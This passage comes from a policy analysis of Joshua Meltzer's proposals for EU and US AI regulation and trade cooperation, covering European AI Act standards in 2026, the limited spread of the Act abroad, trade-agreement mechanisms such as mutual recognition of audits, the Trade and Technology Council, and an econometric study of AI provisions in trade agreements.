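European standards writers have since done what Meltzer anticipated. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope. It includes an annex on ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, so a company that already follows international standards may be able to keep some of its procedures. But the company will have to reassess the risks from the point of view of the people affected.

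A similar gap exists in quality management. In a July webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) told companies that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, do not match the duties in Article 17 of the Act. One missing element was a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains when companies need new standards or certificates, but Article 17 does require such a strategy.

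The draft standard on risk management also lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must set objective criteria for it. Two companies could follow the standard correctly and tolerate different error rates in their hiring tools. The divergent outcomes that worried Meltzer and Tielemans could therefore continue even after every company uses the same standard.

### The European standards in late 2026

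The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out exceptional measures to have the main ones available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The first standard to take legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 mainly covers how a company organises its work, so a developer could follow it fully and still not know whether its hiring tool was accurate enough to sell. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerated in saying that the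 standard "changes everything".

The risk management standard will miss the 2026 target. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, held its public consultation until 11 November. The catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that a draft on logging, the records a system keeps of its operation, also went out for comment in May.

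EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the risk management standard is adopted on schedule and takes as long, companies could rely on it from about the end of June 2027, five months before the high-risk rules for hiring and credit begin. A large company could prepare from the draft, but a small one may not want to pay for work that the final version could make obsolete.

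### Did other countries copy the Act?

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because other governments copy them or because companies apply them worldwide. Meltzer and Tielemans opened their May brief by calling this effect "likely". Later in the brief they wrote, more cautiously, that a successful Act could become a baseline for other governments but might also diverge from other countries' approaches. By September they considered the outcome unclear.

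So far, few governments have copied the Act. In a survey from about 2025 for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anda Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. But the Canadian bill had lapsed in January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament. Brazil's Senate had approved its bill, but industry had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions. Peru had passed two laws modelled on the EU's approach, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them.

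South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU Act's language of risk and transparency but does not require outside audits before sale. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas EU fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland chose lighter approaches than the EU's. Norway is adopting the EU Act, but this is weak evidence that it was persuaded, because its agreement with the EU commits it to following much of the single market's law.

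Bologa blames the Act's complexity, timing and upfront costs. Her cost argument has some force, but she overstates it when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors before launching anything. Most AI is not high-risk, and most providers of high-risk systems in Annex III can assess their own systems. Self-assessment still requires documentation, which may have put governments off.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that the EU will repeat its success with data protection. Privacy law dealt with a fairly well-defined problem, whereas regulators are still unsure which AI risks matter most and how to control them. Crum also argues that the Act gives other governments less to copy because it consists largely of procedures whose content the EU has yet to fill in. He expects the EU and other governments to experiment separately and learn from one another. The EU's adoption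 of the OECD definition fits that description better than it fits the Brussels effect.

Crum considered it too early to measure the Act's influence. That is still true of the high-risk rules' effect on companies' behaviour, since no firm has yet had to decide whether to apply them outside Europe. If a developer improves its training data to satisfy European regulators, it will probably use the better model everywhere, because training a worse one for American customers would cost extra. It has no such reason to register the tool or write a declaration of conformity for those customers.

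European standards may spread to more countries than the Act itself. The members of CEN and CENELEC include the national standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, and all members must adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. The EU's method for managing AI risk will therefore become a voluntary national standard in Britain and Switzerland, even though their governments decided against copying the Act.

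## The 2023 proposals: US legislation, trade agreements and transatlantic forums

Meltzer wrote two pieces by himself in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for most governments. In a short commentary in May, he argued that the United States needed more AI law at home if it wanted influence abroad. In a long paper in November, he proposed using trade agreements to make different countries' AI rules work together.

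### Influence without a federal law

In Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead*, Meltzer responded to a Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed safety requirements for AI models and wanted governments to agree on how to license and audit them. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses, an approach Meltzer compared to the AI Act. Under it, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would face stricter rules than one that books flights.

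Meltzer counted the NIST framework and the Federal Trade Commission's scrutiny of AI as progress, but thought they did not amount to a model other countries could follow. The US was therefore "often left responding to other countries' approaches", above all the AI Act. His argument favours legislation in general, but he did not specify what a comprehensive American approach should contain or choose between Altman's version and Montgomery's.

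He also asked whether government could regulate AI effectively, given how fast the technology was changing, and left the question open. That doubt is much of the case for light federal regulation. A detailed statute can be out of date before it applies, and American agencies can already act under older laws.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cite an estimate of $763 billion for total US investment in AI, against $46 billion for France and Germany combined. This gap is weak evidence for the lighter approach to regulation, because the US already had far more venture capital before the EU had an AI law.

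Since 2025 the US has gained influence abroad without passing the kind of law Meltzer wanted. It leads Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips, which the EU joined in June 2026. That month, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded to the block by telling G7 leaders that both sides had an interest in being able to "safely use the best AI models".

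Control over chips and models gives Washington power that Meltzer did not consider in his commentary. But he was right on the narrower point that other governments have no American law to copy when they regulate hiring tools or medical software. President Trump's AI pact of September 2026 is unlikely to fill that gap because, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), it lets companies police themselves.

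Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, thinks the US is reaching the same protections as the EU through courts and state law. If she is right, Americans may end up well protected, but a foreign government would still find it hard to copy a mixture of court rulings and state statutes.

### From forums to trade agreements

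In his November paper, Meltzer proposed that officials in forums such as the G7 share experience, agree on terms and try out new kinds of cooperation. Trade negotiators would then turn the results into commitments between governments in trade agreements.

Meltzer wanted trade agreements to include, among other things, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 released the code on 30 October 2023. It built on promises that large American technology companies had made to the White House in July to disclose their safety procedures and share information about new risks. Meltzer wanted these promises to become part of agreements between governments.

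Meltzer had precedents in several recent trade agreements that protect the flow of data across borders and stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, with exceptions for regulators. The agreement between New Zealand and the UK also covers AI, including a risk-based approach to regulating it. Australia and Singapore agreed to share research on AI governance and take international principles into account.

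Meltzer expected little from the G20 or the World Trade Organization (WTO) because he thought geopolitical rivalry would block progress there. He thought the G7 was the most likely place for effective discussions, though the US and the EU might move faster and in more detail on their own. The US and the EU had no free trade agreement with each other, and neither belonged to the agreements from which he took his examples of AI clauses, so their officials could develop shared terms and methods but had no existing treaty to put them in.

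### International standards for AI services

One proposal builds on the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which requires governments to base product rules on international standards or justify departing from them. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it leaves out much of the trade in AI. A camera with built-in AI is a good, but a hiring program that a French employer uses over the internet from a US server is normally a service.

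Meltzer proposed that new trade agreements extend the duty to AI services. Governments could adapt international standards to local needs, and a regulation based on such a standard would be presumed consistent with the agreement. If the EU accepted this commitment and then set its own test for hiring tools, the US could ask why the international one was inadequate.

The EU might be able to justify departing from international AI standards. Meltzer conceded that the TBT Agreement lets governments set aside international standards that do not suit their purpose, and concern for fundamental rights has already led European standards bodies to draft their own on AI risk management. He therefore wanted governments to invite comment on their standards work from all interested parties and explain their decisions. This would help show whether a departure served the public or merely protected local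 companies.

Deciding whose standards count as international is also difficult. Under the TBT rules that Meltzer cites, international standards must come from a body open to all WTO members. CEN and CENELEC, whose standards companies will use to comply with the AI Act, do not meet that test. A strict TBT-style duty would therefore put pressure on the main way the EU plans to apply the Act.

### Risk assessment on the food-safety model

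Meltzer took another idea from the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under the agreement, governments can decide how much risk to accept, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than their chosen level of protection requires.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified applicants. The US might tolerate 5 percent and the EU only 2 percent. Under an agreement of this kind, both could keep their limits, but each would have to state which risks it had assessed. If a simple correction brought the tool's error rate down to 1 percent and the EU still banned it, the EU would have to explain why.

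This proposal suits the disagreement the 2021 report found, because it asks governments to share a method but not a tolerance for risk. Meltzer called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "a core expression of sovereignty". But food scientists can often measure how much of a substance harms people, whereas no comparable measure exists for lost privacy or dignity. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work reflects a view of what employers should be allowed to do, which a risk assessment could inform but not settle.

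The food-safety rules have also failed to end disputes between the US and the EU. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the US imposed tariffs in response.

### The NIST framework and shared audits

Governments would also need to agree on what a risk assessment involves. Meltzer suggested that trade agreements incorporate or refer to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations anywhere can use and which already cites international standards. The G7 and US–EU forums could also refer to it.

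The framework could give companies in both markets a common way to organise their work. But it is voluntary and flexible, so following it would not show that a hiring tool met the AI Act's accuracy requirement. An American agency also owns it and could revise it after other governments had written it into a treaty, so the EU would find an international standard easier to accept.

Meltzer wanted governments to agree on who may audit a general-purpose model and what the audit report must contain, and then to accept reports from one another's territory. This proposal went beyond the mutual recognition of conformity assessments. Auditors might examine the company's management, the model and its training data, and the products that other companies build on the model.

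The question has become more pressing since Illinois passed its law on outside audits of frontier developers. But auditors can reuse each other's work only where they have checked the same things. A regulator who reads a report on a company's plans for preventing catastrophic misuse would learn little about whether a customer's hiring tool discriminates.

Meltzer's analysis of risk excluded national security uses and the alignment of very advanced AI with human goals. He thought the G7 and the US–EU forum might be poorly suited to these issues. The exclusion is large for a paper about "foundational" models, his term for general-purpose AI, because some of the newest American laws concern catastrophic risks from those models. His trade proposals fit medical devices and hiring software better.

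### What the Trade and Technology Council produced

Meltzer had the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in mind as the forum for work between the US and the EU, which they set up in 2021 to coordinate trade and technology policy. In December 2022 the TTC adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI. Under the roadmap, officials would work towards shared definitions of terms such as "risk" and "bias", support international standards and tools for measuring AI systems, and track existing and emerging risks.

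The TTC published a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023, including technical terms such as "reinforcement learning" and broader ones such as "accuracy" and "human-centric AI". The two sides described it as a first edition, open to comments and revision. Meltzer saw the shared vocabulary as a foundation for common standards and audits. The list was useful for that limited purpose, because engineers who define "accuracy" differently cannot compare test results.

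The council also contributed to the G7 code. Kerry and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US and the EU had agreed in the TTC to develop a code of conduct for generative AI, before the White House obtained its promises from companies and the G7 took up the work. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting the resulting process, and the OECD had developed a way for companies to report how they applied the code.

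Meltzer had warned that a forum with two members would have limited global influence. The TTC also depended on both governments wanting to continue it. It held its last ministerial meeting of the Biden presidency in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The US–EU AI initiatives that became public in 2026 used other channels. The TTC never produced an agreement for either side to accept the other's AI assessments or audits.

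### The case for a network

In February 2025 Meltzer returned to the subject with Kerry, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Altman had called for an international body for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The four thought it was too early to centralise and preferred a "network of networks", in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work through many overlapping groups.

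Kerry and colleagues compared these overlapping forums to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Overlapping forums may duplicate work, but they also let governments try different approaches and carry on if one group stalls. The G7 code, for example, outlived the most active period of the TTC. They acknowledged that the internet had also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

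The comparison works well for sharing research and ideas, but less well for mutual recognition. If the US and EU stop negotiating, Japan and Canada can keep discussing audit methods, but they cannot make a German regulator accept an American audit. Many of the forums also share members, so a change in US policy can weaken several at once.

The four co-authors found that trade agreements had been "limited so far" in dealing with AI governance and wanted every intergovernmental discussion of digital trade to include it. More than a year after Meltzer's proposals, governments had expanded the forums considerably but had done much less to turn the forums' results into trade commitments. The Forum for Cooperation on AI has continued to study the problem without Meltzer as an author. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, July 2026) discusses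 its recent work.

### Trade talks in 2025 and 2026

The main US–EU trade negotiation of these years led to the Turnberry deal, which the two sides set out in a joint statement in August 2025. They promised to recognise each other's car standards, help their standards bodies cooperate and make conformity assessment easier in more industries. These methods resemble the ones Meltzer proposed, but the statement did not apply them to the AI Act. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

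The European Parliament approved the Turnberry deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, reported that it remained unclear whether the EU's laws on the market power and content duties of large online platforms would survive American pressure. Two months later, the US urged the EU to ease its laws on the environmental and social effects of companies' supply chains, arguing that the EU had already promised not to let them hamper trade, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). A government can therefore use a general trade commitment to seek weaker rules abroad, whereas Meltzer mainly wanted to make different rules compatible.

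Washington also proposed a separate AI partnership in June 2026. The one-page draft called for "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and more investment in both directions. According to 李's *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a Chinese account of American press reports, some member states feared that the US would use the partnership to promote its AI products. The published details include nothing as specific as mutual recognition of audits.

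Pax Silica has become the more active channel. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, Tao (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the Commission described the declaration it joined in June as a political statement with no legal force. In November the US and nine other countries signed a broader San Francisco Declaration, which provides for five working groups, including one on policy frameworks that encourage innovation. The Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days, according to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (观察者网, 2026).

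EU governments had objected to the draft because its definitions were vague and it might limit their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with the US over terms concerning superintelligence, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The dispute shows that the 2023 vocabulary had settled little. The two sides had found it easier to define technical terms for engineers than to agree on language that affects security and trade.

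Similar laws may not be enough to restore cooperation. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they trust each other less. He sees the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. Mutual recognition depends heavily on trust, so this decline makes it harder to achieve.

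### Do non-binding commitments affect trade?

Most of these recent texts create few enforceable duties, so it matters whether non-binding commitments have any effect. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel examined 537 AI-related provisions in 137 trade agreements. About 40 percent of the provisions were non-binding. They chose the provisions partly by following Meltzer's earlier paper on AI and trade, and tested whether countries traded more in sectors that use a lot of AI after signing agreements with more of these provisions.

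They use a gravity model, which compares trade between pairs of countries while allowing for changes in each country and lasting ties between them. They estimate that binding provisions are associated with about 13 percent more trade in these sectors, and non-binding ones with about 12 percent more. These figures apply to the deepest agreements on their scale, so an agreement with one or two AI clauses should have a smaller effect.

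The evidence is fragile because both main results are significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent, and both lose significance when Sisto and van der Marel add earlier or later values of the provisions to the model. A separate test across all sectors gives stronger results, with an effect of about 8.5 percent for non-binding provisions. Even these results may reflect governments choosing to sign such provisions with partners whose trade is already growing for other reasons.

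Sisto and van der Marel also define AI provisions broadly, counting those on customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection and intellectual property, many of which would matter without AI. Their group of AI-intensive sectors even includes wood and paper products, though the results changed little when they used a stricter definition. The trade data end in 2020, before New Zealand and the UK signed the agreement that Meltzer used as a model.

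The most relevant result for Meltzer's proposals concerns a group of newer provisions that includes standards, interoperability and mutual recognition. Non-binding provisions in this group were associated with more trade, but the association weakened after Sisto and van der Marel accounted for countries' data laws and general globalisation. Binding provisions had no significant effect. The study gives some reason to think that a non-binding agreement on AI standards could help trade, but it cannot show whether recognising foreign audits would do so, or whether those audits would protect the people affected by the AI systems.
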